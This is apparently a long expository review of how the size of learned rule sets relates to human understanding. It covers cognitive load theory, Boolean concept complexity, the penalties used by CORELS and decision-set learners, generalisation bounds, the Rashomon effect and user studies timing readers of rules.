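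Intrinsic load depends on element interactivity, which is how much a learner has to consider several elements together. Twenty foreign words take a long time to learn, but a student can learn each one separately, so their interactivity is low. Solving (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *d* for *a* involves only four symbols, but the student has to understand how they are all related before taking the first step. A long rule whose conditions are joined by "and" can resemble the list of words, since a reader can check each condition separately. The theory therefore gives no direct reason to count conditions.

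The limits of working memory are sometimes a reason to make a text longer. Sweller and Cooper (1985) gave some algebra students worked examples, which set out every step of a solution, while others solved the same problems themselves. The students who had studied the examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. By analogy, a bank could add a worked case to its loan policy, following one imaginary applicant through each condition. The policy would be longer but might be easier for a newcomer to follow.

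The benefit depends on what the reader already knows. *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples* (Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues, 2001) reports experiments in which trade apprentices at first learned more from worked examples. This advantage disappeared as they gained experience, and eventually they learned more by solving problems. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. The usual explanation is that experts who have to read unnecessary guidance spend effort reconciling it with what they already know. If this carries over to explanations of models, an explanation that suits a loan applicant may be a poor one for a loan officer, so no single limit on length will suit both.

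### Can researchers measure load?

Many studies use a scale that Fred Paas introduced in 1992, which asks people to rate their mental effort from one to nine. A single rating cannot separate intrinsic from extraneous load, although the theory's advice depends on that distinction. The ratings also depend on when people give them. Schmeck and colleagues (2015) found that the rating people gave at the end of a series of problems was higher than the average of the ratings they gave after each problem.

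A more serious criticism, which Ton de Jong made in 2010, is that researchers often infer the load from the result. This lets the theory fit any outcome. If students learn more from one textbook than another, a researcher can say that it imposed less load, and if they learn more from the book that required more effort, the researcher can say that the effort was useful.

Defenders of cognitive load theory have improved its measures. Leppink and colleagues (2013) wrote a ten-item questionnaire with separate questions about the difficulty of the material and the clarity of the instruction, and found that students' answers fell into separate groups. Sweller proposed in 2010 to define each kind of load through element interactivity, which researchers can estimate from the material before they see any results. Both replies help, but researchers using Sweller's definition must still judge what counts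 as one element for a particular learner. An expert may see a whole equation as one element where a beginner sees seven. Researchers can also record reading times or errors on a second task, although a reader may take longer over a text because it is interesting.

### Concepts with long formulas are harder to learn

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman studied Boolean concepts, in which a logical rule about yes-or-no features determines exactly which objects belong. A literal is a feature or its negation, such as "large" or "not large". Feldman measured a rule's Boolean complexity as the number of literals in the shortest formula that picks out the same objects using only "and", "or" and "not".

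"A and B" has two literals. "(A and B) or (A and not B)" appears to have four, but it is true whenever A is true, so it shortens to "A" and has a complexity of one. "A or B but not both" doesn't shorten in this way:

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

This takes four literals. Now consider a concept that includes an object if an even number of the features A, B and C are present, which is an example of three-feature parity. An object belongs if it has none of the features or exactly two. Listing these four cases takes 4 × 3 = 12 literals. Grouping the cases with A, and those without it, saves two:

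[A and ((B and not C) or (C and not B))] or [not A and ((B and C) or (not B and not C))]

Each half has five literals, so the total is 10.

Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied concepts with three yes-or-no features in 1961. Three such features make eight possible objects, four of which belonged to the concept. There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but only six types if you ignore which feature is which and which of its values counts as "present". Type I was the easiest to learn, followed by Type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally difficult, and Type VI was the hardest.

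| Type | An example of each type: which objects belong | Literals in Feldman's formula | Literals in the shortest formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Those without A | 1 | 1 |
| II | Those with both A and B, or neither | 4 | 4 |
| III | Those without A if C is absent, and those without B if C is present | 6 | 4 |
| IV | Those with at most one of the three features | 6 | 5 |
| V | Those that have A exactly when they have both B and C | 6 | 6 |
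| VI | Those with an even number of the three features | 10 | 10 |

Feldman's numbers match the order of difficulty exactly. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird (2013) note that Neisser and Weene's earlier proposal, which also used the shortest description of a concept, did not explain this order.

Feldman then tested 41 types of concept, with three or four features each, on 215 people. The objects were drawings of "amoebas" that differed in features such as the size and shape of their nuclei. A screen showed every possible amoeba, sorted into examples and non-examples of a species. For concepts with four examples, people could study the screen for 20 seconds. They then saw the amoebas one at a time and classified each from memory.

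People made more mistakes as the formulas got longer. They also did better when the smaller group was labelled "examples". Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy. The second may also explain the old finding that people learn "A and B" more easily than "A or B", even though both have two literals. Only one of the four combinations of A and B fits "A and B", while three fit "A or B".

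### Rival measures of complexity

The exact match with the six types depended on some formulas that were longer than necessary. *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Vigo, 2006) gives shorter ones. Type III, for example, can be written with only four literals, as "(not A and not C) or (not B and C)". The shortest formulas, in the last column of the table, wrongly predict that Type III is as easy as Type II and that Type V is harder than Type IV. Among all 41 types, nine of Feldman's formulas were longer than necessary.

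*Complexity minimization in rule-based category learning* (2007) reached a similar conclusion about the six types. It also found that people's own rules were often longer than the shortest possible one. People may have to work with the first pattern they notice if they haven't found a shorter rule.

Feldman proposed another measure in 2006, which breaks a concept down into implications such as "if A, then B" and gives more weight to those that involve more features. Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, avoids formulas altogether and asks how often an object still belongs to the concept after one of its features changes. In Type I, changing A always removes an object from the concept, while changing B or C never does. The shares of objects that remain are therefore 0, 1 and 1. In Type VI, any change removes the object, so the shares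 are 0, 0 and 0. Treating these shares as coordinates, Vigo measures their distance from zero:

√(0² + 1² + 1²) = 1.41 for Type I, and √(0² + 0² + 0²) = 0 for Type VI

A concept with a larger distance has more regularity and should be easier to learn. Type II has a distance of 1, Types III and IV have 0.87, and Type V has 0.71. Ranking the types by distance comes close to the observed order of difficulty and doesn't require the shortest formula, though it makes Type V slightly harder than Types III and IV.

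Counting the conditions in a set of if-then rules is different from all of these measures. The bank's rules for refusing a loan had three conditions, while its rules for approving one had four. The formula for approval, "no missed payment and (an income of at least 20,000 or a guarantor)", needs only three literals, because it states "no missed payment" once where the rule set has to repeat it in both rules. By Feldman's measure, approval and refusal are always equally complex, because "not" can turn either formula into the other without adding literals.

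A description in ordinary words can also be shorter than either, as with the shopper's "at least two of these four features". "An even number of the three features" is a short phrase, but a rule set would need four rules with three conditions each to express it.

In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary on Feldman's work, Chater (2000) calls the result important but asks how far it extends beyond Boolean concepts. The result also applies less directly to explanations of models, because Feldman's volunteers had to discover a rule from examples and then use it from memory, while someone who reads an explanation already has the rule. The result is therefore better evidence about teaching by examples than about the length of a written rule.

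### Reading, remembering and learning a rule

Suppose a bank refuses anyone who meets all six of these conditions: an income below 20,000, no guarantor, no savings, a rented home, less than a year in the current job, and a requested loan above 5,000. A clerk with the rule on paper checks one condition at a time and stops at the first one the applicant doesn't meet. The clerk needs to remember only that the earlier conditions were met. Twelve conditions would take longer to check but would require little more memory.

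A rule with exceptions can be harder to follow than a rule with more conditions but no exceptions. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with an income below 20,000 unless they have a guarantor. It disregards a guarantor who has missed a payment, unless that was more than five years ago. This policy has only four conditions, but a reader has to keep a provisional answer in mind and remember what could still reverse it. If the bank drew the policy as a tree, the reader could again answer one question at a time. Some of the load is therefore extraneous, because a better layout would reduce it without removing any conditions.

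A layout that makes a rule easy to apply may still leave the policy as a whole hard to understand. An applicant might ask whether savings would help. Under the six-condition rule, savings make a difference only to someone who meets the other five conditions. If the bank has several rules, the answer also depends on whether another rule would refuse that person anyway. To say in general how savings affect the bank's decisions, a reader has to relate many conditions to one another, and Halford's limit may make that hard. Explanations of models often have to answer such general questions, so this difficulty is a better argument for short rule sets than the claim that nobody can read a long conjunction.

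Memory limits matter more when people have to apply a rule without looking at it, as paramedics may at the scene of an accident. Even then, the limit of three to five chunks applies only to new information held briefly in mind. With practice, people can store a longer list in long-term memory, as the residents who remembered Green and Mehr's seven findings seem to have done. To make a rule memorable, a designer may do better to put familiar conditions in a sensible order than to cut a sixth condition.

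Counting conditions also leaves out what they mean. Critics object to model size as a measure of interpretability for this reason, according to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018), which found no generally accepted measure.

### Load in explanations of models

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tried to measure and reduce the cognitive load of an explanation. Their explanations were charts of how a model predicts house prices. A generalised additive model, or GAM, has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the effects. A sparse linear model uses fewer features and gives each a single weight, shown as a bar. COGAM is a compromise that keeps some of the curves, turns others into bars and drops the rest.

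To estimate load, Abdul and colleagues counted "visual chunks". A curve breaks into chunks at its peaks and troughs, so one with three turning points has four chunks. They then timed 305 people as each studied and memorised one of 27 charts. People took longer when a chart had more graphs. But among charts with the same number of curved graphs, people spent slightly less time on those with more chunks, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Nearly all the curves had a similar number of chunks, between three and four on average, so the data could not separate the effect of chunks from the effect of graphs well. The experiment gives more support to counting graphs than to counting chunks. Even with age and accuracy of recall taken into account, the estimates explained only 34% of the variation in reading time.

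In the main experiment, each participant studied one of the three kinds of explanation:

| Measure | Sparse linear model | COGAM | GAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to study the charts | Shorter | Shorter | Longest |
| Redrawing the charts from memory | Better | Better | Worst |
| Matching charts to features from memory | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Self-rated mental effort | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
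| Answering "what if" questions with the charts in view | Worst | In between | Best |

The simpler explanations were quicker to study and easier to remember. But people did best with the most complicated explanation when they could look at the charts again and had to work out how changing one feature would alter the price. A simpler explanation can take more work to use. One participant found that multipliers left too much of the arithmetic to the reader, while others liked being able to read the effect of a change directly from a curve.

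Self-ratings may also be a poor way to compare how demanding explanations are. People rated all three as demanding, at an average of 5.8 out of 7, although their reading times differed. Abdul and colleagues suggest this happened because the ratings were near the top of the scale and people had no other explanation to compare theirs with. The participants were also not typical readers, since only 398 of the 1,858 people who tried to take part passed the chart-reading test. Most of the public might therefore find even the simplest charts difficult.

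In *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, Herm (2023) tested several types of explanation on 271 prospective physicians, using a task about Covid-19. The type of explanation strongly affected their mental load, performance and time on the task. Explanations of a single prediction gave the best performance relative to mental load. Showing readers only the part of a model that concerns their case may therefore reduce their load without simplifying the whole model.

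In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024, presented at a conference in 2025), Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues asked 57 people to rate the mental load of 144 plots of additive models' curves, then compared the ratings with several visual properties of the plots. The number of peaks and troughs predicted the ratings best, explaining 86% of their variation. This supports counting turning points much more strongly than Abdul and colleagues' reading times do. But the ratings measure how demanding a plot seems, which may not match how well people use it. In the house-price experiment, participants gave their best answers with the curves that had taken the longest to study.

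## How are learned rules kept short, and where do the limits come from?

Research on working memory does not supply a maximum number of conditions, but designers of programs that learn rules from data still have to keep the rules short. Otherwise, a program may keep adding rules as long as they improve the fit. Designers limit size in two ways, and they justify the limits sometimes by predictive accuracy and sometimes by the reader's needs.

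### Caps and penalties

A cap forbids any model above a certain size. A penalty allows larger models but worsens their score for every rule or condition they add, so each addition has to improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

Suppose a bank's two rules misclassify 1,500 of 10,000 past borrowers. A third rule would reduce the mistakes to 1,100, and a fourth to 1,090. A cap of two rules would exclude the third, which prevents 400 mistakes, and a cap of four would allow the fourth, which prevents only ten. A program that instead penalizes each rule as much as 100 mistakes would keep the third and drop the fourth. But this penalty does not guarantee a short model, because the program would keep thirty rules if each prevented 110 mistakes.

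### CORELS puts a price on each rule

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present a program called CORELS. It takes a stock of candidate rules and finds the rule list that minimises

*R* = error + λ*K*

The error is the share of training cases that the list misclassifies, *K* is the number of rules (without the final "else"), and λ is the penalty for each rule. With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 cases, adding a rule carries the same penalty as 100 mistakes, so the rule must reduce the total number of mistakes by at least 100 to be worth including. CORELS leaves out a rule that corrects 130 mistakes but makes 50 new ones, because the net reduction is only 80.

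The penalty for each rule also limits how long the best list can be. A list with no rules predicts the more common outcome for everyone and is wrong at most half the time, so its score is at most 0.5. A list of 51 rules would score at least 0.51 even if it made no mistakes. The best list therefore has at most 1/(2λ) rules, which is 50 here.

Each rule in the best list must also classify at least a share λ of all cases correctly. If λ is 0.01, a disease that affects one patient in 200 could never have a rule of its own, however easy it was to diagnose. Angelino and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem when they predicted whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they searched. Police found one in only 3.3% of the searches, so the researchers resampled the training data to correct the imbalance.

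With 1,000 candidate rules, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible lists of up to ten rules. CORELS avoids checking them all by building lists one rule at a time and discarding beginnings that cannot lead to the best list. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.25, and the first three rules of another list already misclassify 23% of the cases. Later rules cannot undo these mistakes, because the first rule that matches a case determines its prediction. Every list that begins this way scores at least 0.23 + 0.03 = 0.26, so CORELS can discard them all at once. When no beginnings are left to extend, the search is complete, which proves that no other list made from the candidates has a better score on the training data.

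One of the resulting lists predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will face a new charge within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18–20, predict yes.
2. Else, if the defendant is aged 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Else, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Else, predict no.

Lists like this were right for 66.5% of new cases on average. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that requires answers to more than 130 questions, was right for 66.0%.

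The number of rules depends heavily on λ, the penalty for each rule. For the weapon searches, CORELS produced two rules when λ was 0.01 and four when it was 0.005. Neither this penalty nor a cap on the number of rules limits the length of each rule, so Angelino and colleagues gave CORELS only candidate rules with one or two conditions.

### Interpretable decision sets put a price on more things

Lakkaraju and colleagues score a rule set on seven quantities, each with its own weight:

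1. The number of rules (fewer is better).
2. The total number of conditions (fewer is better).
3. Overlap between rules that predict the same class (less is better).
4. Overlap between rules that predict different classes (less is better).
5. The number of classes that have at least one rule (more is better).
6. The number of cases that rules match but misclassify (fewer is better).
7. The number of cases that at least one rule classifies correctly (more is better).

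Suppose a new rule for refusing loans has three conditions and matches 200 past borrowers, of whom 180 defaulted. Another rule for refusal already matches 60 of these 180, and there is no other overlap. If *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>7</sub> are the weights, the new rule changes the score by

120*w*<sub>7</sub> − 20*w*<sub>6</sub> − 60*w*<sub>3</sub> − *w*<sub>1</sub> − 3*w*<sub>2</sub>

With *w*<sub>1</sub> = 20, *w*<sub>2</sub> = 5 and the other weights at 1, this is 120 − 20 − 60 − 20 − 15, or 5, so the rule is worth adding. A fourth condition that excluded ten of the borrowers who repaid, and nobody else, would subtract 5 and add 10, so the longer rule would be better.

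Lakkaraju and colleagues also combined penalties with caps. They chose the weights that gave the most accurate predictions (by AUC) on a small part of the data, while allowing at most 15 rules, an average of at most ten conditions per rule, and at most 15% of cases left to the default.

They also removed some of the terms to see what each contributed. These are the results for about 150,000 patients with one of six diseases:

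| Terms in the score | AUC | Rules | Average conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 61.2% | 12 | 3.2 |
| Without the number of rules and conditions | 63.6% | 14 | 6.9 |
| Without the number of classes | 59.3% | 10 | 3.1 |

The penalties on size cut the total number of conditions from about 96 to 38 but also lowered the AUC by 2.4 points. Longer rules predicted better with this much data, so the shorter ones are justified only if they help readers. A smaller set can also give readers less information. The set learned without the term for classes was the shortest of the three, but it had no rule for myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer.

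### A recent method with strict limits

Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez object in *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) that penalties "may still result in complex models". Their program instead strictly limits the number of rules and conditions. The conditions are fuzzy, meaning they can be true to a degree. An income of 25,000 might count as "low" to degree 0.6 and "medium" to degree 0.4, so a small change in income never flips a condition from true to false.

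The program builds each rule one condition at a time, choosing the condition that best separates the classes. It measures how mixed the classes are with Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of their squared shares. Suppose borrowers' degrees of membership in a rule add up to 30 for those who repaid and 10 for those who defaulted. The impurity is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²), or 0.375. If adding "income is high" leaves totals of 18 and 2, the impurity falls to 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.18. The program stops extending a rule when no condition reduces the impurity by more than a set threshold.

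On ten data sets, the better version of this fuzzy method averaged 79.7% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for CART and 83.6% for C4.5, two standard tree learners. The results varied widely between data sets. The fuzzy method was right for 97% of the cases in a data set on wines, compared with 90% for CART, but for only 67% in one on skin diseases, where CART reached 87%. The methods also use different kinds of conditions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the caps.

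### The statistical reason for a limit

*Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) says that CORELS uses its penalty to limit overfitting and to make the list easier to interpret. The same penalty can serve both purposes, but they require different limits.

A standard result in statistical learning theory makes the first reason precise. Take a single rule set, chosen before anyone has seen the data. The probability that its error on new cases exceeds its error on *n* training cases by more than ε is at most e<sup>−2*n*ε²</sup>. A learning program chooses from a whole collection *H* of candidates. The probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most |*H*| times as large, where |*H*| is the number of candidates. Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for ε gives

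ε = √((ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

If the training cases are a random sample from the same population as the new cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate does more than ε worse on new cases than on the training cases. The bound therefore applies to whichever candidate the program picks.

The study of GPS devices by Hauser and colleagues allowed each shopper at most two patterns of up to four conditions. With 16 yes-or-no features there are 34,112 such patterns, which make about 582 million sets of one or two patterns, so ln|*H*| is about 20.2. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 cases, ε is √((20.2 + 3.0) / 20,000), or about 0.034. Accuracy on new cases is then very unlikely to fall more than 3.4 percentage points below accuracy on the training cases.

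Ramon and colleagues allow sets of up to 32 rules, with at most five conditions per rule. The collection of all such sets is far larger, with ln|*H*| about 305 for the same 16 features.

| Training cases | ε for up to 2 rules of 4 conditions | ε for up to 32 rules of 5 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 60 points | over 100 points |
| 1,000 | 11 points | 39 points |
| 10,000 | 3.4 points | 12 points |
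| 1,000,000 | 0.3 points | 1.2 points |

The larger limit needs about 133,000 cases to give the same guarantee that the smaller one gives with 10,000. So the statistical limit loosens as data accumulate, but the number of rules a reader can follow stays the same, whether they were learned from 1,000 loans or a million.

The first row applies to the GPS study, where each shopper judged only 32 devices before the test. A guarantee of 60 points is useless, but the patterns did not necessarily overfit by that much, because the formula covers the worst case and actual losses are usually much smaller.

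The formula also depends on the number of candidate rule sets, not on their length. If experts drew up 1,000 rule sets in advance, each with hundreds of conditions, and a program picked the best, ln|*H*| would be only 6.9. With 10,000 cases, ε would be 2.2 points, which is a better guarantee than the one for two short patterns. Short rules protect against overfitting because there are fewer of them to choose from, so choosing from a similarly small number of long rules would protect against it just as well.

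How a penalty behaves as the data grow can show which purpose it serves. If λ stays at 0.01, a further rule in CORELS must correct at least 100 cases out of 10,000, or 10,000 out of a million. CORELS would therefore exclude a rule that corrects 5,000 cases out of a million, even though such a rule is almost certainly not a fluke. This is far stricter than preventing overfitting requires, but it may be sensible for keeping the list short enough to read.

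The method in Wang (2018), *Multi-value Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification with Feature-Efficient Representations*, starts with a prior that makes small sets of short rules more probable before any data are seen. With the setting Wang uses, each additional rule divides the prior probability by 1 + β, apart from an adjustment for the rule's length and content. If β is 9, adding a rule makes the set a tenth as probable under the prior. A useful rule can still be added if enough cases support it, so the set can grow as the amount of data increases.

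The limit weakens as evidence accumulates, as a statistical limit should, but Wang's stated purpose is to make the model easy to interpret. Wang supports the preference for few features by citing Miller's "magical number seven", which came from experiments on recalling lists and telling tones apart. A limit that weakens with more evidence is poorly suited to a reader whose memory holds a fixed number of items.

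### Is there usually a simple model that predicts as well?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues argue that rules can often be kept short for the reader's sake without losing accuracy, because many data sets allow a large number of different models that predict almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

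*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) measures the effect by the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in a class that are nearly as good as the best one. If 2,000 of a million models come within one percentage point of the best, the ratio is 0.2%. In the paper's experiments, when many models were good, most learning methods performed about equally well, and some simple models were accurate.

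Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why accurate simple models should exist. When outcomes are partly random, the data cannot clearly distinguish the best model from others that are nearly as good, so many models count as good. If there are enough of them, they include whole neighbourhoods of models that make similar predictions. If a simpler class of models can also closely imitate the complicated ones, at least one simple model will fall inside such a neighbourhood and be accurate too.

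*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) reports that good models make up a larger share of simpler model classes, because allowing more complexity adds bad models faster than good ones. This is based on calculations for decision trees and linear models on 19 data sets.

Rudin's own experience fits the argument. When she used records going back to the 1880s to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Engineers could understand the simpler model, and their comments helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions. The short lists for Broward County likewise did as well as COMPAS.

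Rudin accepts that the argument is weaker for problems with little randomness, such as recognising objects in pictures, where very complex neural networks do best. Its other assumption, that simple models can imitate complicated ones, can also fail. An example is the earlier concept that includes an object if it has an even number of three features. If all eight combinations of features are equally common, any single rule with one or two conditions is right exactly half the time, although four rules with three conditions each are always right.

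This assumption may also fail for the data that Ramon and colleagues study. Facebook users in one data set had liked an average of 170 pages out of 55,814, so a rule about any one page does not apply to most users. Ramon and colleagues cite earlier research, including a comparison of 41 behavioural data sets, in which many features contributed to the predictions and models restricted to fewer features were less accurate. So the many-good-models argument gives little support to short rules in the setting where Ramon and colleagues impose their limit, at least if the rules use the original features. This is partly why they group pages into broader categories.

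Even on ordinary tables of data, simpler models are sometimes less accurate. Lakkaraju and colleagues' size penalties lowered accuracy, and Jung and colleagues' five-feature rules were less accurate than random forests. Rudin might reply that these rules were simpler than they needed to be. She considers a model simple if it fits on an index card, and she includes additive models with a curve for each feature, which can predict much better than a few rules.

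Researchers can search for a good short list rather than assume that one exists. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find every good list up to a chosen length, instead of only the best one. An analyst could then pick the list that makes most sense to the people who will use it.

But the argument supports replacing a complicated model with a simple one, which is different from explaining the complicated model. Like the bank's surrogate, a rule set can predict outcomes well and still misdescribe the model, because two models that are each right in 80% of yes-or-no cases can disagree in up to 40% of them.

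### Where do the numbers come from?

Designers who limit size for the reader's sake still have to pick a number, and their choices differ widely:

| Source | Rules | Conditions per rule | Conditions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Angelino and colleagues (Broward County) | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | 15 | 10 on average | 150 |
| Ramon and colleagues | 32 | 5 | 160 |

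Hauser and colleagues and Ramon and colleagues both appeal to cognitive simplicity, but the largest total is twenty times the smallest. Adding one level to Ramon and colleagues' trees would more than double their limit, because a tree of depth six can have 64 rules with six conditions each, or 384 conditions in total.

The limit in the consumer study has the most direct support, because predictions of what shoppers would consider got worse without it. But that test measured how well patterns predict choices, not how well people understand them. It also doesn't support the 32 rules or five conditions that Ramon and colleagues allow. Angelino and colleagues call ten rules a "heuristic" limit on the size of an interpretable list and cite no evidence for the number. Lakkaraju and colleagues write that there is a "cognitive limit" on how complex an understandable model can be, but they don't cite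 a source either. They also don't explain why they set the caps at 15 rules and ten conditions.

Sometimes the number of rules is unrelated to what readers need. *Early prediction of moderate-to-severe condition of inhalation-induced acute respiratory distress syndrome*, a clinical study of lung failure, presents ten rules because its software produces ten by default. Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian rule sets for interpretable classification*, let users adjust the size of the rule set to what their own field considers interpretable. This is reasonable if users know how much their readers can handle, but it gives them no way to find out.

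The numbers are also hard to compare because, as with the coronary-care tree, they depend on what counts as one condition. Wang's rules can include several values in one condition, as in "the state is California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon, and the person is married or divorced". This rule has two conditions, but a method that allows only one value per condition would need eight rules with 16 conditions in total to cover the same cases.

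Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, let a single question in a tree divide a feature into several ranges. One question might send incomes below 20,000 and incomes between 50,000 and 60,000 down the same branch. In their small demonstration, two such questions replace six ordinary ones. But each question takes more effort to read, so the reader's effort may not fall as much as the number of questions does.

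Upadhya and Cohen limit each question to three branches and penalise questions that combine two features. Unlike most of the others, they support their preference for small trees with research on readers, citing evidence that how well people understand a tree depends strongly on the length of its paths and the number of its endpoints. This evidence suits a limit meant to help readers, but it supports smaller trees in general rather than a specific limit such as three branches.

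## Are smaller rule sets easier to use?

People who cap the number of rules assume that a small set is easier to use than a large one. Researchers test this by giving people explanations of different sizes and asking them questions. In the most common test, the simulation task, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. For example, someone who is given the bank's two rules and told that an applicant earns 18,000 and has no guarantor should predict a refusal. In other tasks, people work out what change to the input would alter the output, or try to notice when the model has made a mistake.

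### From formats to sizes

The early experiments mostly compared formats. Subramanian and colleagues (1992) found that people preferred decision trees to tables for games. In credit scoring, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people preferred tables to other kinds of classifier and answered more accurately with them. Lakkaraju and colleagues found that people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from a rule set than from a rule list. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that such comparisons rarely identify which property of a format makes the difference, so their results are hard to apply elsewhere.

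Piltaver and colleagues (2016) asked people questions about classification trees of different shapes. They found that the most important factor in how hard a tree was to use was how far down a reader had to go to find the answer. If so, adding branches elsewhere in a tree need not make it much harder for someone whose answer is near the top.

### What slows readers down?

Lage and colleagues directly varied the size of rule sets in six experiments, which *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019) also describes. They invented rules about which meals or medicines suit various aliens, so that participants couldn't answer from prior knowledge. In one example, an alien who is calm, or nodding when it is sunny, wants either spices or both vegetables and grains. A list next to the rules showed which foods counted as grains.

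In three tasks, participants chose a meal that would suit the alien (simulation), checked whether a suggested meal would suit it (verification), and decided whether that answer would change if one fact about the alien were different (a counterfactual question). Half of the experiments used meals and half used medicines. In each half, one experiment varied the size of the rule set, one varied the number of newly defined concepts, and one varied how often the relevant facts recurred in the rules.

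Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people, 150 for each experiment, but kept only 367 for the analysis. Almost all the others had failed the practice questions. Some of them were probably clicking through to get paid, but others may have found the practice rule sets too hard. The results therefore describe people who are fairly comfortable with logical rules, and may understate how much a long rule set slows everyone else.

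The table gives the extra time for a correct answer. The two figures in each range come from the two domains.

| Change to the task | Extra time |
|---|---|
| One more line in the rule set | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in the output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
| Giving each concept a name instead of writing it out in the rules | 7.9 to 13.0 seconds |
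| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds (not significant) |
| A counterfactual question instead of simulation (in the experiments on size) | 13.7 to 21.0 seconds |

Going from two lines to ten, the full range in the experiments, added only eight or nine seconds. Asking a counterfactual question added more. A designer who knows which questions readers will ask may therefore help them more by answering those questions directly than by removing a few rules.

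The effects of lines and output terms were statistically significant in only one of the two domains, after a correction for the large number of tests. In both reports, the text identifies that domain as meals, but the tables list the significant values under medicines. The same mismatch appears in several other results, so someone probably swapped the labels. The estimates are similar in both domains, so the mix-up matters little here.

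A more serious limitation is that the experiments did not vary the number of conditions in a rule. Lage and colleagues instead lengthened the then-part, the list of suitable foods or drugs, because they considered it harder to read. People could quickly scan the if-part for the words they needed, but had to read the whole then-part to find the answer. Nothing in the experiment on size therefore corresponds to *S*, the limit on conditions per rule. The number of lines corresponds only roughly to *P*, the limit on the number of rules, because a line whose if-part contains "or" would count as two or more rules in a rule set like the bank's.

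The experiment on concepts offers some indirect evidence about long if-parts. Suppose a bank's rules refer several times to applicants with "no savings and a rented home". The bank can repeat those words each time, or define them once as "unsecured" and use that name instead, which makes the rules shorter. In the experiment, people were about 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled everything out, although Lage and colleagues had expected the defined names to make the rules quicker to use. People may have found one long line easier to scan than two short ones that they had to connect.

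Defining terms may still help when readers know the terms well. Each name appeared only twice in the rules, and participants first saw it in that question, so it had little chance to become familiar. A loan officer who uses the word "unsecured" every day might well read the shorter rules faster. But for someone who reads an explanation once, as a rejected applicant might, a rule with more conditions can be quicker to use than a shorter rule with an unfamiliar term.

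Layout can matter as much as size. Yuan and colleagues gave 338 people the same 18 rules, with up to three conditions each, in four different layouts. One was ordinary text, where a feature can appear anywhere in the sentence. The other three gave each feature its own column, so a reader could find every rule that mentioned calcium, for example, by looking down one column. When people had to find the rules that matched a case and identify their most common prediction, they took over 40 seconds with ordinary text but less than 30 with columns. That difference of 18 or 19 seconds is about twice the one Lage and colleagues found when they cut ten lines to two, though the tasks were too different for an exact comparison.

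### Do longer explanations cause more mistakes?

In Lage and colleagues' experiments, no kind of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The estimated effect of the number of lines was close to zero in both domains. But each additional output term lowered the estimated odds of a correct answer by 11% to 13%, which would take someone from 90% accuracy with two terms to about 86% with five. This effect did not remain significant after the correction, but it was in the same direction in both domains, so a small loss of accuracy is quite possible.

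The instructions may also have hidden an effect on accuracy. Participants knew that accuracy mattered more than speed, so they could take more time over a long rule set to avoid mistakes. People in a hurry might make those mistakes. Counterfactual questions did reduce accuracy, even without time pressure. Based on estimates from the experiments on size, someone who is 90% accurate on simulation questions would be only 62% to 69% accurate on counterfactual ones.

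Yuan and colleagues' participants also got nearly every answer right when finding matching rules, whichever layout they used. The set had 18 rules, more than the limits chosen by Angelino and colleagues (ten) and Lakkaraju and colleagues (15). People can evidently use a set of that size for some purposes, although they need most of a minute per question if the layout is poor.

Readers may also have to do more work before they can apply a larger explanation. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports an experiment with models that classify pictures of places. Each explanation gave scores to concepts such as "bed" or "painting", and the model's prediction was supposed to be the class with the highest total. The 125 participants had to mark which concepts they saw in a picture, and a computer added up the scores for four possible classes. Some participants saw ten example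 pictures for each class instead.

| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct predictions of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

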